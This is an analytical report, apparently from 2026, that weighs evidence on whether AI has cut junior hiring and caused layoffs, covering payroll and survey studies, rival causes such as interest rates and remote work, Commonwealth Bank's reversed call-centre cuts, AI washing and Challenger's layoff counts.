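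A more serious difficulty is that jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample of firms, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

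Which estimate of AI's effect is more accurate depends on why young graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, the larger estimate includes harm that AI didn't cause. If AI can now do much of what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

ADP's customers also differ from American employers in general, with more large firms and more exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a national census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of that difference comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. The study's findings may therefore not hold for young workers in general, but they are better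 evidence about the office jobs Altman was talking about.

Official records that match workers to employers give some support to the idea that AI has reduced the hiring of young workers. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, ranks combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Employment in less exposed industries held steady.

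### Firms that adopted AI

Two studies compared employers that had adopted AI with employers that had not, and reached opposite conclusions about junior staff.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the online CVs of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. They used a language model to exclude advertisements that merely mentioned AI. By March 2025, 10,433 firms qualified, which made up 3.7 per cent of the firms in the sample but had about 16 per cent of the jobs.

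Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9 per cent at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave, so the fall came from reduced hiring. Adopters also became less likely to include tasks that AI can do in their advertisements for junior jobs, which is more direct evidence of AI's role than the fall in employment.

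Hosseini and Lichtinger also tracked junior employment before and after each adopter's first integrator advertisement. Adopters and other firms showed no significant difference in the two years before it. Junior employment at adopters began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8 per cent lower after two years.

These firms alone can't account for much of any national fall in junior employment. If they employed 16 per cent of all junior staff, a 9 per cent fall would reduce junior employment across the sample by about 1.4 per cent. Other firms may have cut junior hiring because their staff were using AI without a specialist's help, but this method would count them as non-adopters.

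*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on much better information about who was using AI. The researchers worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and customer support specialists. The 2024 survey had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's job, hours and earnings up to December 2024.

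Employment had weakened for young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, as it had for young Americans. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut junior employment any more than other workplaces. They had not changed whom they hired either, even when they also paid for company chatbots and training. Chatbot use had close to zero average effect on users' earnings and hours, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

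The Danish data are the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, since the decline was no worse where employers promoted the technology. But even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used them at work. If every employer in Denmark had cut junior hiring because of AI, those that promoted it would not have stood out. The data also end before AI agents became common in offices.

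The two studies may disagree because they define adoption so differently. An employer that encourages chatbots may just want its staff to write reports faster, whereas one that hires a specialist to build AI into its systems is probably trying to change who does the work. If so, the American result is the better guide to what happens when firms reorganise around AI, and the Danish one to what had happened at most firms by the end of 2024.

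ProMarket reported that Swedish employers with high exposure to AI hired fewer people aged 22 to 25, while departures changed only about a quarter as much as hiring. Swedish employment protection limits dismissals, so an employer that wants fewer juniors has a strong reason to stop recruiting them. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite work by the economist Klein Teeselink that links AI to a decline in junior employment in Britain. *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring, but that figure covers young people in every kind of work, so it is not much evidence about AI.

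### When the decline began

If AI caused the decline, it should not have begun before employers had AI worth using. Several researchers think it did.

The study of programmers and copywriters that The Decoder cited is probably *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), although that paper covers 22 broad groups of occupations, not those two in particular. Frank and colleagues estimated workers' monthly risk of claiming unemployment benefit in each group from 2015 to October 2025. In groups exposed to AI, such as computing and office administration, the risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when AI's effect should have been growing.

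Many new graduates can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduates of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes did, and this shortfall also appeared before ChatGPT. But these graduates were also taking fewer well-paid jobs of all kinds, so the shortfall was not specific to work that AI could do.

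Advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began falling relative to others at a similar time, before 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026). The gap stopped growing after 2023. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and concluded that the cause was "something else".

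Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was already diverging. Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young employment in the most exposed fifth had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gains by November 2022. The other 17 took the most exposed group well below its relative position in 2018 and 2019. The end of the pandemic boom can't explain this further fall, which continued for more than three years after the gains had gone.

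This is a good argument, but a cut in hiring can take years to have its full effect on employment. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and the firm replaces them with 25 new graduates. If it cuts its annual intake to 20, it will employ 95 people aged 22 to 25 after one year, 90 after two, 85 after three and 80 after four. The number then stays at 80. A single cut in hiring in mid-2022 could therefore have kept reducing young people's employment until mid-2026. If the gap continues to widen through 2027, that explanation will become much less plausible.

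The same example helps explain why Tucker found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 although employment had not. The firm used to hire 25 graduates a year, a quarter of its workforce of 100. If it hires 20 when its workforce is 80, that is still a quarter. The rate returns to normal because the workforce has shrunk, but the firm still hires five fewer graduates a year.

The best reason to think AI's effect began later comes from the Stanford researchers' own work. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) revisits the comparison within firms and finds that the decline became significant only in 2024. It concludes that other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier fall.

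| Source | What it measures | When the decline begins |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | Advertisements for exposed jobs | Before 2022 |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment claims in exposed occupations | Early 2022 |
| Deming, in OPB | Junior hiring | About mid-2022 |
| Tucker | Hiring of people aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries | Just after ChatGPT's release, with some earlier shifts |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior employment at firms that adopted AI | Early 2023 |
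| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in exposed jobs, compared within firms | 2024 |

The dates in early 2023 weaken the case that AI is to blame, because few firms could have automated much junior work within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, the hiring could return. However, Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans accordingly.

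Most plausibly, something else started the decline in 2022 and AI added to it later, probably from 2024. That fits both the decline's early start and the growing gap in the payroll records, although no study has cleanly separated the two causes.

### Interest rates, tax and remote work

Higher interest rates are the leading candidate for what started the decline in hiring. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, called this "the most plausible explanation" for the pattern in the Stanford data. Google sells AI and so has an interest in that conclusion, but Frank and colleagues reached a similar result. In their data, the gap in unemployment risk between occupations more and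 less exposed to AI follows the interest rate closely. Once they account for interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release adds almost nothing to the explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Allowing for interest rates changes their estimate only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects how rates affect industries that produce goods, so it may miss the damage to software companies.

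Tucker's estimate falls between the two positions. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but Tucker found no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring after ChatGPT. Rates also stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, while the payroll gap kept growing.

A change in American tax law began to affect companies at about the same time. From 2022, firms had to spread the tax deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of claiming it at once. This made developers more expensive in the short run. Frank and colleagues offer the tax change only as a hypothesis, and it can't explain the whole payroll gap, which is about as large when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computing jobs.

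Among graduates, remote work is a stronger rival explanation. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, argue that managers find it harder to train beginners remotely and so prefer to hire people who need less training. They estimate that remote work explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young American graduates. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the study found little gap in unemployment between younger and older graduates in jobs that people can't do from home.

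Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose by a fairly small amount, from an average of 3.1 per cent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–2025, according to CBS News. If remote work explains 64 per cent of that rise, it accounts for about 0.4 percentage points and leaves 0.2 for everything else, including AI. That remainder would be two more unemployed people per thousand young graduates in the labour force, far fewer than a jobs apocalypse implies.

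But graduates who take jobs that don't need a degree don't count as unemployed. In the payroll study, they show up as lower employment in exposed occupations, which is one reason it finds a much larger effect. Allowing for remote work reduces its estimate only from 18 points to 15. Remote work probably explains some of the decline in office hiring, but it can't easily explain why young workers also fell behind in exposed jobs that people mostly do on site, a category that includes bank tellers and receptionists.

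### A weak market for beginners

Young people also suffer when employers of all kinds stop hiring. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which workers keep their jobs and newcomers can't get in. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, also treats low hiring as a major cause of graduates' troubles. Its *Class of 2026* found no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries, which employ only about a tenth of college-educated workers.

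The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that growth in young adults' employment rates has lagged behind that of other workers at every level of education. If AI were the main cause, young people without degrees should have escaped most of the effect, because fewer of them do office work. This suggests that a more general cause is responsible for much of the lag, though AI could still have made things worse for graduates.

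A general hiring freeze could produce some of the pattern that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and employment in the 22-to-25 group depends heavily on that year's hiring. But the researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, where this later entry matters less.

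A second St. Louis Fed analysis, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes a third of the rise in young workers' unemployment rate to demand for "AI jobs". According to CIO Dive, these are advertised posts that require skills such as machine learning. The figure therefore concerns employers' demand for AI skills and can't show how many junior jobs AI has automated.

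### Advertisements for entry-level jobs

The most encouraging evidence about graduates comes from job advertisements. The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (April 2026) describes an analysis of 155 million American advertisements posted since 2018 and collected by the data company LinkUp. Entry-level jobs made up 12.6 per cent of those advertised in 2025, a larger share than at any time in the previous eight years except during the hiring boom after the pandemic. The researchers concluded that demand for new graduates had strengthened in the AI era.

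The number of entry-level job advertisements can fall even as their share of all advertisements rises. Suppose employers place 1,000 advertisements, 120 of them for entry-level posts. If the total falls by 17 per cent to 830 and the entry-level share rises from 12 to 12.6 per cent, only about 105 entry-level posts remain. The University of Maryland's *ChatGPT Fueling AI Job Surge Amid Overall Employment Slowdown* (2025) reported the same 17 per cent fall in all American advertisements between late 2022 and late 2024.

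LinkUp's *This Week in Jobs Data* confirms that active entry-level advertisements fell by 28 per cent, from 2.65 million in early 2022 to 1.9 million in September 2025. LinkUp says ChatGPT accelerated the decline, but the number peaked months before ChatGPT's release. LinkUp's data have supported headlines about both new opportunities for graduates and the disappearance of starter jobs.

The New York Fed compared job advertisements for junior and senior posts within occupations highly exposed to AI and found that both had moved roughly in parallel since 2022. This result is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, because junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones if AI were replacing beginners in particular.

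The two findings may differ because advertisements show the level of a job, while payroll records show the age of the person hired. In a weak market, employers can fill junior jobs with experienced 30-year-olds. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs would then fall at similar rates while employment of people in their early twenties fell faster. The payroll records are therefore more relevant to graduates.

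The total number of job advertisements can also hide a change in the kind of work on offer. The economists Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu examined 77.8 million advertisements from 186 countries, according to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*. The employers most exposed to AI did not necessarily advertise fewer jobs, but a smaller share of their advertisements were for work that is easy to automate, and a larger share required judgement and communication. Those requirements may favour experienced applicants even if the total number of vacancies stays the same.

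*AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (Athreya, 2026) summarises New York Fed surveys in which firms reported very few layoffs due to AI and said they would much rather retrain staff than dismiss them. These answers are consistent with a fall in junior hiring, since a firm can retrain its existing staff without recruiting anyone new. The firms also expected to reduce their hiring plans further because of AI, especially for college-educated workers.

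### A large loss in a small group

The Yale Budget Lab's finding that AI had not measurably changed overall employment is compatible with severe job losses among young office workers. Suppose, for illustration, that workers aged 22 to 25 who are exposed to AI make up 2 per cent of all employment, and their number falls by 15 per cent. If nothing else changes, total employment falls by 0.3 per cent (0.02 × 0.15). Growth of 1 per cent in the rest of employment would more than offset that loss.

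About 165 million Americans are in work, so 0.3 per cent is roughly 500,000 people. Spread over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026, that is nearly 12,000 jobs a month, which is not far from Goldman's estimate that AI removed 16,000 a month. A loss of that size would be hard to see in national statistics, though graduates looking for a first office job might notice it.

A calculation with the actual shares in the payroll study gives a similar result. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10 per cent of the sample, and in November 2022 about 57 per cent of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Young workers in those occupations were therefore less than 5.7 per cent of the sample. The 11 per cent decline in their employment reduced total employment in the sample by at most 0.6 per cent, which was far too little to stop that total from growing. The effect on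 national employment would be smaller, because exposed occupations are more common in the sample than in the country.

Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Working in a less exposed job is better than unemployment, but it can still be a loss, as for a graduate who trained as an accountant and works in a warehouse.

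The age figures count against Altman's June 2025 forecast that entry-level workers would do best. A year later, employment of experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI was well above its 2022 level, while employment of beginners was below it. He may yet be right if employers come to value young people's fluency with AI more than experience, but their hiring so far does not reflect that preference.

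Altman's remark in Sydney is much easier to defend, because he never said how large a loss he had expected. The 11 per cent fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs is much smaller than the loss of half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei thought possible by 2030. Someone who had expected a quarter of these jobs to disappear by mid-2026 could be relieved at 11 per cent, even if AI caused all of it. So Altman's remark can be true even if AI is making it harder for young people to start a career, which the evidence suggests it has probably been doing since about 2024.

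## Whether the job cuts that companies blamed on AI were caused by it

Layoffs attract more attention than a halt in junior hiring, because people lose jobs they already have. By the time Altman spoke in Sydney, many employers had cited AI as a reason for their layoffs. In its coverage of his remarks, Reuters named HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Commonwealth Bank as companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs.

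Employers that blame job cuts on AI can be wrong about the cause and may have reasons to misstate it, so their announcements, which look like the most direct evidence against Altman's claim, may not be reliable.

### The companies Reuters named

Reuters gave no figures for any of the four companies, so it is unclear how many jobs "some jobs" means. It named HSBC without describing the jobs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that greater use of AI would probably lead to job losses there, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. That forecast doesn't show how many jobs Amazon had cut because of AI by May 2026.

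Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, had apologised a week before the conference for remarks about how AI would affect "lower-value human capital", according to The Star's *Top Australian banker flags job cuts as more AI tools roll out* (2026). The phrase suggests which staff he thought AI could replace, but not how many. The backlash also shows that executives can face criticism for blaming job cuts on AI, which matters when judging how often companies do so falsely.

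Commonwealth Bank, Altman's host, is the best documented of the four because the union representing its staff challenged the cuts. It is also an odd example of a company replacing people with AI, because nine months before Altman spoke it had cancelled the only large group of redundancies it had clearly blamed on AI.

### Commonwealth Bank's call-centre jobs

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiry line. The next month it announced 90 job cuts, including 45 call centre jobs that the bank said the bot had made unnecessary, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The other cuts included staff who answered customers' questions in online chat. The union said that the bank's Indian subsidiary was doing the same work and advertising for more people.

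The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Even if it had, that seems too small a reduction to make 45 people redundant. If a call takes ten minutes, including notes afterwards, and a full-time employee spends 35 hours a week on calls, then 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is the work of nine or ten people. Each call would have to last about 47 minutes to keep 45 full-time staff busy.

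Call-centre staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the union's *WIN*. Both accounts could be true if, for example, the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more, leaving staff with 1,000 extra. The bank refused to disclose its call volumes, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

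In August the bank reversed the job cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment had not considered everything relevant to the business and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". It apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between staying, moving to another job at the bank and leaving with a redundancy payment. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

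The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs". The overtime makes that less likely, because a bank that only wanted an excuse to save money would gain little by dismissing people and then paying their colleagues extra to do the same work, unless it planned to move the calls somewhere cheaper. More likely, the bank trusted its bot and did not check whether the bot had reduced the work enough.

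Later reports described the cancelled cuts as if they had gone ahead. In February 2026, the Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit* stated that the 45 workers "were made redundant after training chatbot systems that ultimately replaced their roles". Some of them may have taken the payment and left, but according to the union's earlier account, all of them could have stayed. The South Western Times also reported that a chatbot had made the 45 roles redundant, so anyone collecting examples of AI layoffs from the news in 2026 could easily have counted those roles.

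### The bank's other cuts

The bank announced five other rounds of cuts between June 2025 and July 2026, and AI's part in them is much less clear.

| Announced | Jobs | Main areas | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 283 | Technology and retail banking services | None given; the union suspected a move to India |
| July 2025 | 90 | Call centre and online chat | Voice bot blamed for 45, which the bank reinstated |
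| October 2025 | 108 | Mostly retail banking services | None, according to the bank |
| February 2026 | About 300 | Mostly technology | No specific link |
| April 2026 | About 120 | Includes 43 at its subsidiary Bankwest | Automation directly affected six positions |
| July 2026 | 276 | 176 in technology and engineering | "Workflow automation" among several reasons |

Excluding the 45 reinstated jobs, the bank said it would cut about 1,130 positions, or a little over 2 per cent of its workforce of more than 50,000. The number of people who left could be lower, because some may have moved to other jobs at the bank.

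The bank did not always want AI associated with its cuts. It told staff that the October round had nothing to do with AI or offshoring, according to Finance Sector Union's *CBA acknowledges they got it wrong, then announces 108 job cuts*. In February it did not publicly announce its cuts, and the news came from a union press release, according to Capital Brief's *How CBA set the tone as corporate Australia faces AI jobs crossroads*. The bank publicised its A$90 million training programme the same day. Two weeks earlier it had reported a half-year profit of A$5.4 billion, and Comyn had said he expected AI to affect the labour force less than "perhaps some have predicted".

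News reports linked job cuts at Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) to AI more strongly than the evidence supported. South Western Times reported that nobody had specifically tied the bank's February redundancies to AI. Two months later, *CBA to axe over 100 more jobs in AI push* (Preston, 2026) described the same redundancies as part of a wider effort to adopt it. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) linked the April round to AI in its headline, but reported that automation had directly affected six positions, about one in twenty if that figure covers the whole round. The staff who lost their jobs included mobile lending managers, who help customers apply for home loans.

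The union instead attributes the cuts to the bank moving work to India, where pay is lower, and has some evidence for this. The bank at first denied that it was replacing any of the 283 jobs it cut in June 2025. The Fair Work Commission then told it to carry out a review, which found that two of the roles were going offshore, and the bank withdrew 30 advertisements for jobs in India with matching titles, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*. The review showed that the denial was false, but two roles are less than 1 per cent of the cuts, so it did not show that offshoring explained the whole round.

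The same dispute returned in July 2026, when the bank attributed its cuts to automation, reorganisation, streamlining and merging of existing functions. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA accused of using fake redundancies to offshore more Australian jobs* (2026) replied that the Indian subsidiary was again advertising similar roles. If the bank hires an engineer in Bengaluru to do what an engineer did in Sydney, AI has not taken the job. The distinction doesn't help the Australian engineer, but it matters for any forecast about AI.

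### AI as a replacement and as an expense

AI can lead to job cuts without taking over any of the workers' tasks. An employer that blames job cuts on AI may have made them because AI now does those tasks, because it needs the money to pay for AI, or for an unrelated reason it would prefer not to give.

Salesforce's 4,000 customer service cuts are among the clearest examples of replacement, since its chief executive said the company needed fewer people. The best test of such a claim is whether the company can manage without the workers it cut. Information Age named two companies that could not entirely do so. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, rehired some customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots, and IBM rehired after using AI to replace much of its human resources department. AI may still have taken over some of the work at both companies, since a company that replaces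 100 people and rehires 30 has still cut 70 jobs.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the main example of a company cutting jobs to pay for AI. In April 2026 it announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, 10 per cent of its worldwide staff. Preston reported that the company was cutting costs to fund record investment in AI. In the April *Challenger Report* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said of technology companies generally that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

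If each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, dismissing them would save $2.4 billion a year, which the company could spend on chips and data centres. The saving would be the same whether AI could do all of their work or none of it. If AI could do none of it, Meta might share the work among the remaining staff or abandon some projects.

Meta's cuts differ from the usual kind of displacement because no machine took over the work. AI was still a cause if Meta would have kept these people had it spent less on the technology. That is hard for outsiders to establish, because a company pays wages and buys chips out of the same revenue, so the savings from a job cut can't be traced to a particular purchase. Meta could also have borrowed more or accepted a lower profit. And a company that had hired too many people would rather tell shareholders that it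 was cutting jobs to invest in AI.

The difference between replacing workers with AI and cutting jobs to pay for it matters for Altman's forecast. Replacement should spread as AI improves and gets cheaper, and could reach almost any office. Cuts that pay for AI should be concentrated in the few companies that spend enormous sums on it, and should become less common if that spending falls. These cuts could happen even if AI were useless. High AI costs can protect employees when an AI agent would cost more than they do, as the large AI bills at Uber and Microsoft suggest, but can also put employees at risk in companies that buy a lot of AI anyway.

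Some of the money also pays other people to do jobs such as wiring data centres and designing chips, but few of the people Meta dismissed could quickly become electricians.

### The evidence for AI washing

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Altman told CNBC-TV18 that there was "some AI washing", meaning companies "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". He said there was also "some real displacement" and that he didn't know the exact percentage. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, reported that Altman expected AI's real effect on jobs to become "palpable" over the next few years.

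Under his definition, cuts blamed on AI are AI washing if the company would have made them anyway. Commonwealth Bank's 45 call-centre cuts were probably a mistake rather than AI washing, because the bank would have had little reason to make them without the bot. Meta's cuts were not AI washing either if the cost of AI made them necessary.

Altman had an interest in whether AI caused the cuts, because if companies are blaming it for ordinary layoffs, his industry is being blamed for harm it didn't cause. But he also conceded that AI had displaced some workers and predicted that it would displace more. He would have had little reason to do that if he were only trying to protect his company's reputation.

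Others have suggested why companies might exaggerate AI's role. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, thinks some use AI to explain away weak profits that came from mishandling cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions. David Stout, the founder of webAI, wrote that technology founders tell stories about mass displacement because they are under pressure to justify their huge spending on AI. He argues that their companies want investors to believe AI can replace workers, whether or not it has replaced any yet.

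A survey published in February 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, is often used as evidence of AI washing. Researchers asked thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected employment at their companies since ChatGPT's release, and Rogelberg reported that nearly 90 per cent said it had had no effect. If executives blame AI in public but tell researchers it had no effect, some of the public statements are probably false.

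But the executives who reported no effect may not be the ones who blamed AI for job cuts. If 900 of 1,000 companies saw no effect, 50 hired more people because of AI and 50 cut jobs because of it, then 90 per cent would report no effect, and all 50 that cut jobs could truthfully blame AI. If those 50 included the largest employers, they could account for most of the layoffs in the news. The survey is good evidence that AI had not yet affected employment at most companies, but much weaker evidence that the companies that blamed AI were lying.

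Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, sees no sign in employment data that AI is replacing people on a large scale, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). But AI could still be replacing some people, in numbers too small to show up in national figures.

Some employers have openly named AI as a reason for large cuts. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 1,000 people, 16 per cent of its staff. About 40 per cent of employers told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that they expected to cut staff because of AI. If a company had already decided to replace people with AI, it did not invent that reason when it made the cuts, though it may still be wrong about what AI can do.

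The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's effects were beginning to appear in broader data. Revised figures showed that American employers added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, while the economy was growing at an estimated annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the last quarter. He calculated that productivity rose 2.7 per cent over the year and attributed part of the increase to AI. Higher productivity makes it more plausible that companies could manage with fewer people, but it can't show whether any particular company dismissed people for that reason. Productivity also rises when employers get more out of the same staff without any new technology.

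Companies also have reasons to hide AI's role. Winters had to apologise for his comments, and Commonwealth Bank kept quiet about its February cuts. The Australian telecoms company Telstra said its plan to cut more than 500 roles in 2025 did not result from its increased use of AI. That may be true, but a company that had replaced staff with AI and feared a union dispute would say the same. Public statements could therefore understate the number of jobs lost to AI as well as overstate it.

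Nobody has measured what share of the job cuts that companies blamed on AI was AI washing, so Altman was right not to give a percentage. To measure it, researchers would need to see each company's internal plans or compare the company with a similar one that did not use AI.

### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

Most news reports about AI layoffs use the monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. The firm counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reason each employer gives, and it has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. It gains publicity from its layoff figures, but it also publishes the total number of cuts, so readers can see what share employers attributed to AI.

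By the end of April 2026, the last full month before Altman spoke, employers had attributed 49,135 job cuts to AI that year. By the end of November, the number was 142,393, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The total since 2023 is 214,218, so about two-thirds of all the cuts ever counted this way came in the first 11 months of 2026.

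| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | 1,483,035 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–April 2026 | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
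| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The earlier figures come from two Challenger, Gray & Christmas reports, *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) and *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026). Some figures for shorter periods are differences between the firm's running totals.

The count relies on the reasons employers give, so it includes any AI washing. It also simplifies layoffs that have several causes. In the June report, the cuts listed under the different reasons add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under only one reason. Andy Challenger said in April that chemical companies had mainly blamed AI for their cuts but were also being hurt by foreign competition.

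The AI category can also include both jobs that AI takes over and jobs cut to pay for AI. Challenger said technology companies often cited their spending on AI. If Challenger put all 8,000 of Meta's cuts under AI in April, they would make up more than a third of that month's AI total of 21,490. An older category for automation, "technological update", had only 1,353 cuts in the first half of 2026. Many employers may now use "AI" for changes they would once have described as new software.

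The firm counts announced job cuts, some of which may not happen for years, if at all. CME Group (2026), which runs financial markets, advises caution because the report doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones. The firm also notes that some of the cuts are early retirements or other voluntary departures.

In November, the Ohio-based consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and gave AI as one of the reasons. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 job cuts that month, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of the increase in both figures.

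If one company's plan accounted for 15,000 of the 20,992 job cuts attributed to AI in November, the remaining cuts would total about 6,000. Spread over the 49 months to the end of 2030, the plan would remove about 300 jobs a month. The company might not need to lay off many people. If 6 per cent of its workers left each year and it replaced none of them, its workforce would shrink by about 22 per cent in four years.

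Challenger drew a different conclusion from November's figures, saying that AI was "back in a big way" and that the companies citing it were no longer only technology companies. The second claim is better supported, since insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. But because the numbers come from so few large companies, one month is not enough to show that AI layoffs have spread across the economy.

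### AI cuts compared with all layoffs

Job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160 per cent in the first 11 months of 2026, but total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. More than half of that decline came from government job cuts, which fell by 92 per cent. They had been high in 2025 because the government's cost-cutting programme, DOGE, led to 293,753 announced cuts, mostly among federal workers and contractors.

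Outside government, announced cuts still fell by nearly a quarter. Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while cuts for other reasons fell by about 290,000. Employers may have started blaming AI for layoffs they used to attribute to restructuring or weak sales, or business may have improved in 2026 while AI began to replace more people. The totals are consistent with both explanations, but they show that AI had not pushed announced layoffs above their previous level.

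Technology companies are the best place to look for an effect of AI. They announced 139,156 job cuts in the first half of 2026, 83 per cent more than a year earlier, but only 39,294 from July to November, about half as many as in the same months of 2025. Their total for the 11 months was 178,450, which was 16 per cent more than in the same period of 2025 and 26 per cent of all announced cuts.

The timing of the layoffs is only weak evidence against the idea that AI was replacing workers. AI models became much better during 2026, so if they had been steadily replacing workers, there should have been more layoffs in the autumn than in the spring. Layoffs fell instead, which fits better with a round of cost-cutting in the spring, when the trade publication HR Dive noted that Meta and Microsoft were both investing heavily in AI. But a company that dismisses a tenth of its staff in April has less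 reason to do it again in October, whatever caused the first cuts.

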